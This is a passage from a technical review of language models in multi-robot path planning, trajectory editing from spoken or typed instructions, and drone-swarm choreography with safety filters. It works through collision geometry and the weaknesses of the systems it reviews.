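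Neither test repeats the one from 2024. Zhao and colleagues used different maps, and their models are no longer current. Rodríguez Salgado's mazes had only one traveller. Eder and colleagues cite a 2025 follow-up by Chen and colleagues for their statement that step-by-step prompting works poorly beyond small, stylised problems. But a 2025 paper can't show how 2026 models would handle several robots on the room and maze maps. The old failure rates shouldn't be quoted as current, and there is no good replacement for them.

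Feng and colleagues added a small neural network, trained to imitate conflict-based search, to a language model. With GPT-3.5 and 16 robots on an empty 20 × 20 map, this raised the success rate from 57% to 66%. The combined system took 2 seconds, against 32 for their version of conflict-based search, though that comparison leaves out the faster conventional planners. In a test with four real wheeled robots in a space of 5 × 4 cells, all four reached their goals, while with GPT-3.5 alone one did not.

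### Correcting the model's routes with geometry

A language model can still propose routes if other software decides whether they are safe to drive together. Khatana, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning*, give each robot its own model, which writes a list of places to visit. A conventional planner joins these places into a path, which becomes a trajectory ξ_i(t), the position of robot i at time t. A geometry program, the verifier, then tests every pair of robots:

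$$\|\xi_i(t) - \xi_j(t)\| \ge d_{\min} \quad \text{for every time } t$$

The distance between robots i and j must never fall below a chosen limit. If the verifier predicts a violation, it sends the affected model the other robot's name, the time and place of the conflict, and the smallest predicted distance. That model plans again while the other robot keeps its route. This repeats until the verifier predicts no conflict.

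This feedback contains much the same information as a rule in conflict-based search. However, conflict-based search tries both ways of removing a collision and keeps the alternatives until it has found the optimal solution. Here a single model generates another route, with no guarantee that it will be better or that the rounds will ever end. Keeping the other route fixed at least prevents the two robots from dodging in the same direction.

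Khatana and colleagues tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with two vehicles on a shared road network. The vehicles had to visit 2, 5 or 9 targets in any order and return to their starting points without coming within 7 metres of each other. For comparison, a single model planned for both vehicles. It planned faster when there were few targets, but the gap narrowed as the number rose. More targets also made it harder to finish without a conflict, because the trajectories were longer and the vehicles met more often.

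These results give only a rough picture. The paper doesn't name the language model or state the number of trials. Its three main measures are two planning times and path length, so it is unclear how often the vehicles succeeded. The planning time for the two-model version is an average over the two models, so where it equals the single model's time, the system has used about twice as much computation.

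The clearest practical finding is that the models consistently produced routes that followed the roads when the prompt listed each junction's neighbours, in the style of "from J4 you can go to J3, J5 or J9". When the prompt instead gave the coordinates of every junction, the routes were occasionally shorter, but the models were more likely to name a point that was off the map or otherwise invalid. In a warehouse, such a point could be in the middle of a rack. A list of neighbours avoids this because the model only has to pick the next junction from those listed.

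Other comparisons confirm that the format matters, but no single format was consistently best. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, which had no neighbour lists, o3-mini succeeded in 78% of cases with the floor plan drawn as a text grid and in 51% with a list of obstacle coordinates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with the coordinates (45% against 33%). Designers therefore need to retest the format when they change the model.

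Khatana and colleagues also used the method for two simulated drones. They flew only one real drone, so the flights tested whether it could follow a planned path around obstacles but not whether two real drones would stay apart.

### How long R2 has to wait

The crossing of R1 and R2 shows what the verifier adds to a plan on a grid. Both robots drive at 1 m/s, so R1 is at (t, 0) after t seconds. If R2 starts d seconds late, it is at (5, t − d − 5) once it is moving. The square of the distance between them is

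$$D^2 = (t-5)^2 + (t-5-d)^2$$

The first term is zero when R1 reaches the crossing, at t = 5, and the second is zero when R2 does, at t = 5 + d. The sum is smallest halfway between these times, at t = 5 + d/2, when each term is (d/2)². The least distance is therefore

$$D_{\min} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Without a delay, the robots meet at (5,0) after 5 seconds. To keep their centres at least 1 metre apart, R2 has to wait √2 seconds, or about 1.41.

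Conflict-based search had one robot wait for one step, or one second. That was enough on the grid, because the two robots were never in the same cell at the same step and never swapped cells. But their centres come within 0.71 metres of each other at 5.5 seconds, so two loads a metre wide would collide. A verifier that requires at least 1 metre between centres would reject this plan and return the time and distance. If the model then made R2 wait for 2 seconds, the centres would stay at least 1.41 metres apart and the plan would pass.

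The verifier can make a similar mistake if it checks the distance only at whole seconds. With a one-second delay, the robots are exactly 1 metre apart at 5 seconds and at 6, so the check would pass even though they come closer in between. The software has to test at much shorter intervals or calculate the minimum distance directly.

Whichever robot waits at its starting point, the other drives past within 5 metres of it. With the 7-metre minimum separation from the CARLA tests, no delay would be long enough, and one robot would need a different route.

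Grid planners can allow for the size of robots too. Liu, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *LSRP\*-LA*, note that most of them assume each robot fits in one cell and all robots move in step. Their planner makes neither assumption, and they tested it with up to 800 simulated robots.

These distances are based on predicted motion. If R2 waits for exactly 1.41 seconds but R1 sets off half a second late, the minimum distance between them falls from 1 metre to 0.65 metres. Designers need to allow a margin for such delays and include a safety filter that acts while the robots are moving.

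### Which part of the work to give the model

Chen and colleagues described a dilemma in giving a language model a path-planning tool. A tool that plans for one robot lacks information about which collisions to avoid, while a tool that also removes the collisions solves the whole problem without the model's help. Khatana and colleagues split the work, so that software finds the collision and the model chooses how to respond. Tuzov and colleagues leave all the route planning to the tool, and their language model names only the robots and the goals. In the reported simulations the tool was LNS2, which starts from a full set of routes and repairs the ones that collide.

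For the warehouse, it is better for the language model to name only the goals. The path finder resolves collisions by systematic search, without another call to a language model for each conflict. The evidence also covers larger teams. Tuzov and colleagues' system used twenty simulated robots, and tests of dedicated planners have used hundreds, while the evidence for verifier-mediated planning covers two vehicles. Choosing goals also seems to suit language models better. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 agents chose their own goals on a grid, and the team finished almost as quickly as with an optimal solver, provided the prompts contained explicit figures.

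The main argument for letting the model propose routes is that it can account for things the map leaves out. If the operator adds that the floor in aisle 2 is wet, the model can send R1 another way. But it can do that without drawing the route itself, by marking aisle 2 as blocked or slow and leaving the search to the path finder. *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, favours this approach of combining exact algorithms with guidance from a language model.

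The two arrangements also fail differently. A model that can't find compatible routes keeps producing proposals that are rejected, and the operator notices because no robot moves. A path finder can also fail to return a route, as LNS2 did for one formation, but it can't detect that a goal is wrong.

Eder and colleagues use language models in a third way, to write the route planner itself. Coding agents, language models that can edit and run programs, improved the planner over many rounds of simulation. No language model runs while the robots are driving, so this is the designer's role that Strobel and colleagues describe. In a simulated warehouse with 65 robots, the resulting planner completed 775 orders an hour, compared with 488 for the existing software of KNAPP, the warehouse-automation company where several of the researchers work. The agents' search took about 178 hours and cost roughly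 $4,800. The new planner's lead was often larger in five other warehouses, but KNAPP's software had not been tuned for those.

In the new program, a robot may start a short stretch of its route only if the space it will sweep through doesn't overlap with the space of any other movement in progress, even if the robots would pass through at different times. R2 would have to stay back until R1 had finished the stretch that includes the crossing, rather than wait for exactly 1.41 seconds. The move must also leave a way to bring all the robots back to positions from which any of them can reach its goal. Eder and colleagues prove that under stated assumptions these rules prevent collisions and permanent jams, but they admit that programs written this way become tangled and are hard for engineers to check or change.

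## Changing one robot's trajectory with an instruction

Suppose R1 already has a trajectory from its pallet to the dock. The operator sees it on the screen and types "further from the gate" or "slower here". The software has to change some waypoints or speeds and leave the rest unchanged.

An edit takes the old list of waypoints and speeds τ, the instruction and the positions of nearby objects, and returns a new list:

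$$\tau_{\text{new}} = f(\tau,\ \text{instruction},\ \text{objects}), \qquad \tau = \{(x_i, y_i, z_i, v_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}$$

An instruction rarely specifies how far to move the path or how much of it to move. *OVITA* (Maurya, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone asking a robot to stay farther from a cup. One user might expect a slight change next to the cup, while another might expect the whole path to shift.

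### Two earlier approaches

Bucker, Figueredo and colleagues (2022), in *LATTE*, trained a neural network, LaTTe, to change a robot's trajectory according to an instruction. An older language model called BERT encodes the instruction as a list of numbers, and a second model matches its words to pictures of the objects. LaTTe combines these outputs with the original waypoints and the object positions, then produces a new trajectory one waypoint at a time. The researchers used software to generate 100,000 examples from random paths, template sentences and hand-written forces that pushed each path in the direction the sentence described. A setting called the locality factor determines how far along the path a change spreads.

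Ten people tried LaTTe. When they typed instructions in their own words, they rated the result as better in 46% of cases, the same in 30% and worse in 24%. When the instructions used only words from the training data, 8% of the results were worse.

*ExTraCT* (Yow, Garg and colleagues, 2024) handles the language separately from the geometry. Engineers define eight kinds of change by hand, such as moving left or moving away from an object, and list some typical phrases for each. A small language model encodes the operator's sentence and all the phrases, and ExTraCT applies the change whose phrase has the encoding most similar to the sentence's. For a change relative to an object, it moves only the waypoints within 30 centimetres of that object.

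On about 65,000 examples from LaTTe's dataset, ExTraCT and LaTTe both got about 92% of the directional changes right. For changes in the distance to an object, ExTraCT got 86% right and LaTTe 53%. An edit counted as right if the path's closest waypoint moved in the correct direction by any amount, so guessing would score about 50%.

Yow and colleagues looked for the cause of LaTTe's errors in the sentence encodings. "Stay closer to the Egyptian cat" and "Stay further away from the Egyptian cat" had a similarity of 0.91, where identical sentences score 1. "Walk a bit further away from the Egyptian cat" means nearly the same as the second sentence but had a similarity of only 0.89 to it. They used a different encoder from LaTTe's, so this is a plausible explanation of LaTTe's errors but not a direct test.

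ExTraCT has the same weakness. It matched "Stay further away from the pineapple" to the phrase "Stay close to pineapple" and chose the opposite change. It can warn the user when the best match scores below 0.6, but phrases with opposite meanings can score far above that. However, engineers can see which phrase it matched and add the missing one. Doing so removed all the mismatches in one set of user instructions, whereas engineers could not trace some of LaTTe's errors to a cause.

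### Code as the editing rule

In OVITA, a large language model writes a new program for each instruction instead of choosing from a fixed list of changes. An edit goes through five steps:

1. Software builds a prompt from the instruction, a description of the scene and the object positions. The prompt also names the functions that the program can call to get the trajectory and the objects.
2. The model writes a plan in words and a Python program in a single response.
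3. An interpreter runs the program, which produces the new waypoints. An optional optimiser then adjusts them to fit physical limits.
4. The user sees the old and new trajectories together, along with the plan and the main values in the code. Another call to a language model produces an explanation in plain language, covering the method, the values and any assumptions.
5. The user keeps the result or types a correction.

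A program can make changes that ExTraCT's list doesn't include, such as moving a path left by exactly 0.2, shifting the goal down while the other waypoints go up, or adding waypoints to make a spiral halfway along.

Before typing a correction in OVITA, the operator chooses whether it applies to the "original" or the "current" trajectory. Suppose the operator asks for R1 to pass the gate one metre further out, sees the result and types "make it two metres". With "original" selected, OVITA adds the correction to the first instruction and runs a new program on the original trajectory, so R1 should end up two metres further out. With "current" selected, OVITA runs the new program on the trajectory it has already changed, so R1 could end up three metres further out.

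### A rule that moves the wrong waypoints

Maurya and colleagues print one of the generated programs. The instruction was to move closer to a cassette at constant speed, and the program moved every waypoint 10% of the way towards the cassette. Reversing the direction gives a rule for "further from the gate":

```python
factor = 0.1
for point in trajectory:
    for axis in ["x", "y"]:
        point[axis] += factor * (point[axis] - gate[axis])
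```

This multiplies every waypoint's distance from the gate by 1.1. A waypoint 10 metres away moves by one metre, and a waypoint one metre away moves by only 10 centimetres. The operator was presumably worried about the second one, which moves least. Other rules that fit the same words give very different results:

| Rule | Waypoint 10 m from the gate | Waypoint 1 m from the gate |
|---|---|---|
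| 10% further | 11 m | 1.1 m |
| One metre further | 11 m | 2 m |
| At least three metres away | 10 m (unchanged) | 3 m |

The operator could easily miss the problem on a plot, because most of the line has visibly moved. The explanation helps only if the operator realises what "10%" means for the nearest waypoint. A simple test would catch the mistake by comparing the path's shortest distance to the gate before and after the edit, and rejecting the program if the increase is too small. *SkillComposer* (2026) reports that a loop of generating and testing programs substantially improved the reliability of another robot-programming system.

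The 10% rule also moves the ends of the path. If the dock is 20 metres from the gate, R1's last waypoint moves two metres, and the pallet ends up in the wrong place.

### What the optimiser limits

OVITA's optimiser is a quadratic program, which minimises a sum of squared terms subject to linear limits. It looks for waypoints and speeds x that minimise

$$\lambda_{\text{dev}}\,\|x - x^{\text{ref}}\|^2 + \lambda_{\text{smooth}}\,\|D_1 x\|^2$$

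The first term keeps the result close to the reference x^ref, the trajectory the model's program has just produced. D₁x lists the differences between successive waypoints, so the second term discourages sudden jumps in position or speed. The two weights λ set how much each term counts. The limits keep the robot inside its workspace, below a maximum speed and away from obstacles.

The optimiser cannot correct a misunderstanding, because it stays as close as possible to the edited path. If the program moves R1 towards the gate by mistake, the optimiser keeps that change as long as the path stays within the limits. As printed, an optional rule fixes the start and goal at their positions in x^ref. If the 10% rule has already moved the last waypoint away from the dock, the optional rule keeps it in the wrong place.

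The obstacle limit needs care too. OVITA surrounds each obstacle with a sphere of radius R around a centre o, and the printed condition for a waypoint x_t with safety margin δ is

$$\|x_t - o\|^2 \ge R^2 + \delta^2$$

With a radius of 1 metre and a margin of 0.5 metres, the right-hand side is 1.25, so the waypoint has to be at least √1.25, or about 1.12 metres, from the centre, whereas most people would expect 1.5 metres. The waypoint can therefore be as close as about 12 centimetres to the surface of the sphere, instead of 50. To get the full half metre from this formula, a designer would have to enter a margin of about 1.12 metres.

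*IROSA* (Knauer, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) uses the more obvious rule in its own system, adding the margin to the radius before comparing distances. For the same obstacle, the sum is 1.5 metres.

### How people rated the edits

Maurya and colleagues tested OVITA on 230 trajectories: 75 from LaTTe's dataset, 75 with freer and more complex instructions, and 80 for wheeled robots, drones and robot arms. They ran each trajectory with three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro), which gave 690 evaluations. Thirty people took part, half of them robotics experts. For each edit, one participant could give feedback to correct it, and a different participant then rated the result from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 counting as success.

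On average, 81.4% of the edits succeeded, and feedback improved the results with all three models. OVITA also beat LaTTe and ExTraCT on both sets of trajectories. But it was much slower, taking about 12.3 seconds per edit, compared with 3.2 for LaTTe and 0.4 for ExTraCT. That delay matters mainly if R1 is already driving.

About 92.9% of the generated programs ran without crashing. When a program crashes, the robot can keep its old trajectory. If all the crashed programs were counted as failed edits, roughly 11% of the edits ran but were wrong.

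Participants rated the usefulness of the explanations 4.1 out of 5 on average, but the study did not measure whether the explanations helped anyone spot a bad edit.

### Choosing a tool instead of writing code

Knauer and colleagues retested OVITA on a real industrial task in which a robot arm moves a bearing ring from a box to a measuring station. They compared it with IROSA, in which the language model only picks a tool that engineers have already tested and fills in its parameters. One tool changes the speed, another adds a waypoint, and a third pushes the path away from an obstacle. Each tool rejects values outside its permitted range. The researchers used ten prompts with five runs of each, and the table shows how often the robot still completed its task:

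| Type of edit | OVITA with Gemini | OVITA with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | IROSA with Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Path correction | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 30% | 0% | 100% |

This comparison favours IROSA, because IROSA's developers ran it and the system's three main tools match the three types of edit exactly. They describe the Gemini results as consistent with OVITA's original publication, but the two scores of 30% are hard to reconcile with that description.

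Part of the gap may come from the studies' different definitions of success. In OVITA's study, people judged whether a plotted path matched the instruction. In the retest, the robot also had to pick up the ring and insert it. A path shifted left as a whole can look right on a plot but miss the ring by several centimetres.

Like other systems restricted to a fixed list of tools, IROSA can't make a spiral. Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *MOMO* that open-ended changes require generated code, which in their view means giving up safety guarantees. A warehouse loses little by doing without open-ended changes, because operators will mostly want carriers to slow down, keep away from something or go round it, and tested tools can cover all three.

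Tools don't prevent every unrequested change. In the path-correction test, the model sometimes also changed the robot's speed, and the change passed validation because it was within the permitted range.

### How much slower is "slower"?

An instruction can be ambiguous even when it includes a number. When a user asks IROSA to slow down by 50%, it makes the time between waypoints 1.5 times as long. A carrier moving at 1 metre per second then slows to 0.67 metres per second, although many operators would expect 0.5.

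When an instruction such as "go slower" doesn't include a number, the designer has to choose a default. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BRIDGE, a system for robots that help older people with feeding, washing and scratching. In BRIDGE, "go slower" halves the speed and "go faster" doubles it. "Slightly" and "much" produce smaller and larger changes, up to a factor of 3, and the robot's hand never exceeds 0.1 metres per second. Changes accumulate, so saying "go slower" twice reduces the speed to a quarter.

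For an instruction such as "go slower near my arm", the change is strongest at the named place and fades with distance. BRIDGE multiplies the speed at a distance d by

$$1 + (k-1)\,e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$$

where k is the change at the place itself and σ sets how far the effect spreads. Wang and colleagues print the formula for increases and state that decreases work similarly. They set σ to 7 centimetres, which suits an arm. In a warehouse it might be two metres. With k = 0.5, a carrier that normally drives at 1 metre per second would pass the gate at 0.5, drive at about 0.70 two metres away and at 0.93 four metres away. The waypoints nearest the gate change most, which is the reverse of the 10% rule.

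Maurya and colleagues list "very" and "relatively slower" among the vague terms that OVITA may misinterpret. "Slower" can at least be measured against the robot's current speed, but "well away from the gate" gives no reference distance. It is therefore safer if the site's engineers set a default, say three metres from the edge of the gate, and the screen shows the boundary so that the operator can change it. Dragging a line on a map may be easier than describing its exact position, and MOMO lets users do this as well as speak.

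In BRIDGE's user study, with 18 people aged 74 to 90, the system responded to 17% of what people said with a clarifying question. In one condition, the robot paused after each request and then carried on exactly as before. Many people in the washing task, who usually asked for more or less pressure, still reported that they had succeeded, and some in the feeding task believed that the robot's speed had changed. An operator who types "slower" could make the same mistake about R1, so the screen should show the old and new speeds as numbers.

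### Objects with a shape and several instructions at once

LaTTe and ExTraCT treat each object as a single point, which works badly for large objects. If the software measures from the centre of a four-metre-wide gate, it can treat a path that passes one metre from a gatepost as three metres from the gate.

*GELATO* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) instead fits simple shapes, such as boxes and cylinders, to data from depth cameras and measures the distance from each waypoint to the nearest point on the shape. A language model turns the instruction into constraints that specify what to change, relative to which object, in which direction and how strongly. The software then moves the waypoints in many small steps, each combining the requested change with forces that keep the path smooth, close to its original form and clear of obstacles.

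In one test, a real robot arm was told to move close to a book. A version that treated the book as a point drove the arm into it, while GELATO moved the arm closer without touching the book. When told to move closer to a table, the point-based version lowered the path only near the middle of the table, while GELATO lowered it across the whole surface.

GELATO also handles several instructions at once, which can undo each other. Suppose R1 drives along a corridor with the gate on the south side and a workbench on the north side. "Further from the gate" moves the path one metre north, and "further from the bench" moves it one metre back. Each edit works when the software makes it, but R1 ends up where it started. GELATO tries four strategies in parallel:

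- apply all the instructions together with equal weight
- apply them together, with more weight on those that involve important or fragile objects
- apply them one after another in the order the user gave
- apply them one after another in an order that the language model chooses by importance and fragility

A program called the observer then checks whether each finished path follows every instruction. If none of the four paths passes, GELATO adjusts the strengths and ranges of the changes and tries again, for at most three rounds. Huang and colleagues found little improvement after that, mostly because the remaining instructions conflicted with each other. For example, if R1 is already in the middle of the corridor, no strategy can move it away from both sides, so the operator has to choose between them.

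The combined system succeeded more often than any single strategy, partly because its design requires only one of the four to pass. Ten people also gave 400 ratings and preferred GELATO to LaTTe, but LaTTe dates from 2022, and the study does not compare GELATO with OVITA.

The observer's distance check compares the average distance between the object and the five closest waypoints before and after the edit, so it can miss a single waypoint that moves the wrong way. Suppose those waypoints are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres from the gate, an average of 3 metres. If an edit changes the distances to 0.8, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5 metres, the average rises to 3.36 metres. The check for "further from the gate" passes, although R1 now comes 20 centimetres closer to it. Checking the smallest distance as well would prevent this.

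### What happens between the waypoints

Like a distance check at whole seconds, OVITA's obstacle limit leaves gaps, because it applies only at the waypoints. If two waypoints are both a distance D from the centre of an obstacle and s metres apart, the straight line between them comes as close as

$$D_{\min} = \sqrt{D^2 - (s/2)^2}$$

For the obstacle with a radius of 1 metre, OVITA's printed condition allows waypoints 1.12 metres from the centre. If two such waypoints are one metre apart, both pass the check, but the line between them passes √(1.25 − 0.25), or exactly 1 metre, from the centre and touches the obstacle. If the waypoints were 1.5 metres from the centre, the line would stay 1.41 metres from it.

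In general, the printed condition keeps the line between neighbouring waypoints out of the sphere as long as the waypoints are no more than 2δ apart. But this may use up the whole margin, leaving none for the width of the robot or an overhanging pallet.

An edit can also make this problem worse. The 10% rule widens the gaps between waypoints by 10%. LaTTe has a similar weakness. It moves each waypoint towards its new position in small steps and stops that waypoint if it reaches a forbidden region. Two neighbouring waypoints can stop on either side of a corner of the region, so that the line between them cuts across that corner. IROSA also checks separate points, but its tests used 500 of them, so the gaps were much smaller. Software can avoid the gaps by calculating the shortest distance from the obstacle to each line segment.

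### When a safe edit blocks another robot

None of these editors takes the other robots' trajectories as input. They edit one trajectory and treat the surrounding objects as stationary, so an edit can pass every check and still cause a collision with another robot.

In the crossing example, R2 waits 1.41 seconds to stay at least one metre from R1. The operator now tells R1 to slow down by 50% near the gate, which is on its way to the crossing. Under IROSA's rule, a 2.8-metre stretch that used to take R1 2.8 seconds now takes 4.2. R1 therefore reaches the crossing 1.4 seconds late, at almost exactly the same moment as R2, and a request to be more careful causes a collision. Checking R1's route against walls or racks wouldn't reveal the problem, because the route hasn't changed.

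Moving the path can create a similar conflict. If R1 passes the gate two metres further out, it may end up in the lane R3 uses in the opposite direction. R1's new path would then clear the racks but block R3.

The software therefore has to compare R1's new trajectory with every other robot's after each edit, even if only R1's speed changed. If it finds a conflict, it can replan the other robots' trajectories or reject the edit and show the operator which robot is in the way. Conflicts are harder to resolve when one instruction changes several robots' trajectories at once, because there may be no unchanged trajectory to plan around.

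## Changing the motion of a whole group and keeping it apart

If the operator tells all three carriers to pass two metres further from the gate, or a show designer tells twenty drones to "move faster", every trajectory changes at once. *SwarmGPT* (Schuck, Dahanaggamaarachchi and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how to handle this. It describes a system in which a language model designs drone shows to music and separate software keeps the drones apart. An earlier proof of concept, *Swarm-GPT* (2023), used nine drones, and the later system flew up to 20 real ones and simulated up to 200. All of them are Crazyflies, palm-sized aircraft with four rotors, and any contact between two of them can make both crash.

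### From a song to a choreography

SwarmGPT produces a show in four steps:

1. Software analyses the song. It computes a novelty function, which measures how much the sound changes from one moment to the next, and treats the peaks as beats. It labels each beat with its novelty, loudness and chord.
2. GPT-4 receives the labelled beats and designs the show. It can specify movements only at beat times.
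3. A program turns the design into a reference trajectory for each drone, meaning the path the drone should follow if nothing gets in its way.
4. A safety filter adjusts these references so that the drones can fly them without colliding.

GPT-4 sometimes omits a beat, leaves a drone without a position, names a movement that doesn't exist or specifies a motion beyond the drones' physical limits. The software then sends GPT-4 a failure report, and GPT-4 generates another response. Schuck and colleagues call this self-correction.

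Two results suggest that the shows fit the music. In 70 shows for seven songs, the drones' average speed peaked and dipped in time with the beats, partly because the model can only place movements on beats. The second result is more informative. The model designed 25 shows for an upbeat song and 25 for a slow one, and it set a speed parameter clearly higher for the upbeat song.

Users can revise a finished show by prompting the model again in ordinary language. In a study, ten people each tried to make one ready-made show faster, make another higher and reduce the circular movements in a third. They were satisfied after about two minutes, and the measured speed, height and number of circular movements changed as intended. The study doesn't report any spoken requests, and a voice interface would add the recognition errors that Ameri and colleagues found. SwarmGPT's *Demos* page has videos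 of a show set to a Chopin nocturne before and after reprompting.

### Waypoints or motion primitives

Schuck and colleagues compared two ways for GPT-4 to describe a drone show. One uses waypoints, where GPT-4 writes three coordinates for every drone at every beat. A show with 50 drones and 30 beats needs 4,500 numbers, and GPT-4 has to keep the whole shape consistent while writing them one by one.

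The alternative is to use motion primitives, ready-made movements with a few adjustable parameters. SwarmGPT has 12, including rotate, helix, spiral and wave. GPT-4 chooses a primitive, its parameters and the beats at which it starts and ends. A program then computes each drone's position with a formula of this general form:

$$T(c_n,t) = M(c_n) + \sum_p \big[A_p(c_n)\sin \omega_p t + B_p(c_n)\cos \omega_p t\big] + \sum_q C_q(c_n)\,t^q$$

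Here c_n identifies drone n's place in the formation, and M is a fixed point. The sine and cosine terms produce repeating motion, such as a circle or a wave, and the powers of t produce steady movement in one direction. Together they can produce a helix, which combines a circle with a steady climb.

To rotate the formation, the model gives an angle, and software uses this formula to calculate the rest. For half a turn in four seconds, the angular speed ω is π/4, or about 0.79 radians per second. A drone one metre from the centre flies at 0.79 metres per second, and a drone two metres from the centre at 1.57. If the speed limit is 1 metre per second, the outer drone can't fly fast enough, so the model has to set a smaller angle or a later end beat. A pure rotation leaves the distance between any two drones unchanged, so they can't collide during it if they started far enough apart. The same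 is true when the software moves a whole group two metres to the left.

The danger of collision comes when the drones move from one primitive to the next. If a helix ends with the drones stacked vertically and a wave starts from a flat grid, all the drones have to fly to their new places at once, and their paths may cross.

For each swarm size, the researchers had the model design 15 shows, three for each of five songs. Waypoint designs succeeded about 50% of the time with 10 drones, less than 20% of the time with 50, and never with the largest swarms. Designs using primitives succeeded about 85% of the time with the smallest swarm and about 65% of the time with 200 drones. With up to two rounds of self-correction, their success rate was between 85% and 100%. With only 15 shows per size, 85% and 100% differ by about two shows.

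The success rates measure how often GPT-4 produced a design with valid syntax that never assigned two drones to the same position at the same time. They don't measure whether the drones could fly the design safely or whether it looked good. GPT-4 is also an old model by now.

Like IROSA's fixed list of tools, the library of primitives limits flexibility, as Schuck and colleagues acknowledge.

### The problem each drone's filter solves

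The filter treats each drone's motion as an optimisation problem. It looks for the smoothest motion that satisfies a list of conditions. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the problem is

$$\min \sum_i \alpha\,\lVert p_i^{(D)}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert u_i^{(D)}\rVert^2$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
p(t_s) &= r(t_s) && \text{required positions at set times}\\
p_{\min} \le p_i &\le p_{\max} && \text{arena bounds}\\
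\lVert \dot p_i\rVert &\le v_{\max} && \text{speed}\\
f_{\min} \le \lVert \ddot p_i + g\rVert &\le f_{\max} && \text{thrust}\\
\lVert p_i - p_{j,i}\rVert^2_{\Theta^{-1}} &\ge 1 && \text{distance from every neighbour } j
\end{aligned}$$

At time step i, p_i is the drone's position and u_i is the position command that the filter sends to it. The reference trajectory is r. One dot above p means velocity, and two dots mean acceleration. The superscript (D) stands for a high-order rate of change, which is large when a motion is jerky, and α and β are weights. The thrust condition includes gravity, g, because a drone uses much of its thrust to stay in the air. Further conditions describe how a drone responds to commands and prevent jumps between consecutive commands.

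The filter covers only the next few moments of each drone's flight. Eight times a second, the software solves a separate problem for each drone and sends it the first part of the solution. Each problem uses the neighbours' plans from the previous round to predict their positions. This keeps the problems small and lets a central computer solve them in parallel, but the neighbours' plans are always slightly out of date.

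This filter's objective does not measure how far the new motion is from the requested one, whereas a safety filter usually changes the requested motion as little as possible. The drones stay close to the choreography because they have to be at the required positions at the set times. If the model's choreography includes a small loop between two beats and the filter requires only the positions at the beats, the smoothest path is nearly straight and the loop disappears. Sampling the choreography more often preserves more of the movement.

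Fixed positions can also make the problem impossible to solve. If the model requires two drones to be too close together at the same beat, no motion can both reach those positions and keep the drones far enough apart. The design has to change, because a better solver wouldn't help.

### Keeping drones out of each other's air

The last condition is that no drone's centre may enter the ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, around a neighbouring drone. The ellipsoid's shape allows for downwash, the fast stream of air that rotors push downwards. Preiss, Hönig and colleagues (2017) warn in *Downwash-Aware Trajectory Planning for Large Quadrotor Teams* that downwash can cause a catastrophic loss of stability in a drone flying underneath, so drones need much more room vertically than sideways.

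Take an ellipsoid that extends 0.3 metres from the centre sideways and 0.9 metres up and down (these are illustrative values). If two drones are Δx and Δy apart horizontally and Δz apart vertically, the condition is

$$\left(\frac{\Delta x}{0.3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta y}{0.3}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\Delta z}{0.9}\right)^2 \ge 1$$

| Position of the two drones | Left-hand side | Result |
|---|---|---|
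| 0.5 m apart, side by side | (0.5/0.3)² ≈ 2.78 | Passes |
| 0.5 m apart, one above the other | (0.5/0.9)² ≈ 0.31 | Fails |
| 0.2 m sideways and 0.6 m vertically | 0.44 + 0.44 ≈ 0.89 | Fails |

The straight-line distance between the drones in the last row is 0.63 metres, greater than for the pair in the first row, but the lower drone is still in the disturbed air.

Preiss and colleagues chose their own values by flying two Crazyflies, one directly above the other, at various distances and recording how far each strayed from its position. They settled on 0.3 metres vertically and 0.12 metres sideways. They also found that an aggressive controller kept position errors very low even in the disturbed air, but that the drones could then crash when they came close. A small position error therefore does not by itself show that a distance is safe.

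These values don't transfer directly to SwarmGPT's formula. Preiss and colleagues give each drone its own ellipsoid and don't let any two ellipsoids overlap, so the drones' centres must be at least 0.6 metres apart vertically. SwarmGPT uses a single ellipsoid and only keeps the neighbour's centre out of it, so copying 0.3 metres into its formula would halve the required distance. An upright ellipsoid is also a simplification, because a drone tilts when it accelerates, which moves the disturbed region. *DCAD* (2019) describes enlarging the ellipsoid to allow for this.

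### How much the filter changed

Schuck and colleagues plotted the distances between drones and found that some came closer than the limit unless the filter was on. Across 15 shows with 20 drones, the filter moved the trajectories by an average of 8.49 centimetres when the model used primitives and 23.02 centimetres when it used waypoints. The difference matters for a show because shifts of 23 centimetres can blur a tight formation, though an average can hide a much larger change to one drone at one crossing.

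The filter's computing time per drone rose from about 2.9 milliseconds with 10 drones to 23.1 with 200. At eight rounds a second, each round must finish within 125 milliseconds. If a computer solved the drones' problems one after another, a round would take 29 milliseconds for 10 drones but 4.6 seconds for 200, so large swarms need parallel computing or planning in advance. For the real flights, Schuck and colleagues computed all the trajectories before take-off to avoid delays and to make sure that the solver had found an answer, although the filter was fast enough to run live for 20 drones.

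That option suits a show, where the music is known and nobody walks through the arena. A warehouse operator could also compute the first trajectories in advance, but the filter would have to keep running once the carriers met people or a late forklift.

The solver's method also affects how often it finds a solution. Many planners replace the curved boundary of the ellipsoid with a flat one, which makes the problem easier but rules out some safe motions. Adajania, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *AMSwarm* that planners using this approximation often fail to find a solution in cluttered spaces. Their method keeps the curved boundary and alternates between simpler subproblems. In simulation, it improved the success rate by an average of 72% and computed each drone's motion 42 times as fast as the methods they compared it with. SwarmGPT's solver builds on this method.

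### Newer models and weaker filters

Newer models are better at writing waypoints. In *SkySim*, Shibu, Saleh and colleagues (2026) asked a newer Gemini model for the coordinates of shapes such as a circle, a cube and a Christmas tree, with 3, 10 and 30 simulated drones. It produced correct positions in every test, taking about 50 seconds for 30 drones. These were single, static shapes with no beats to match, so the result isn't directly comparable with SwarmGPT's. Still, the earlier figure of 50% for 10 drones is out of date.

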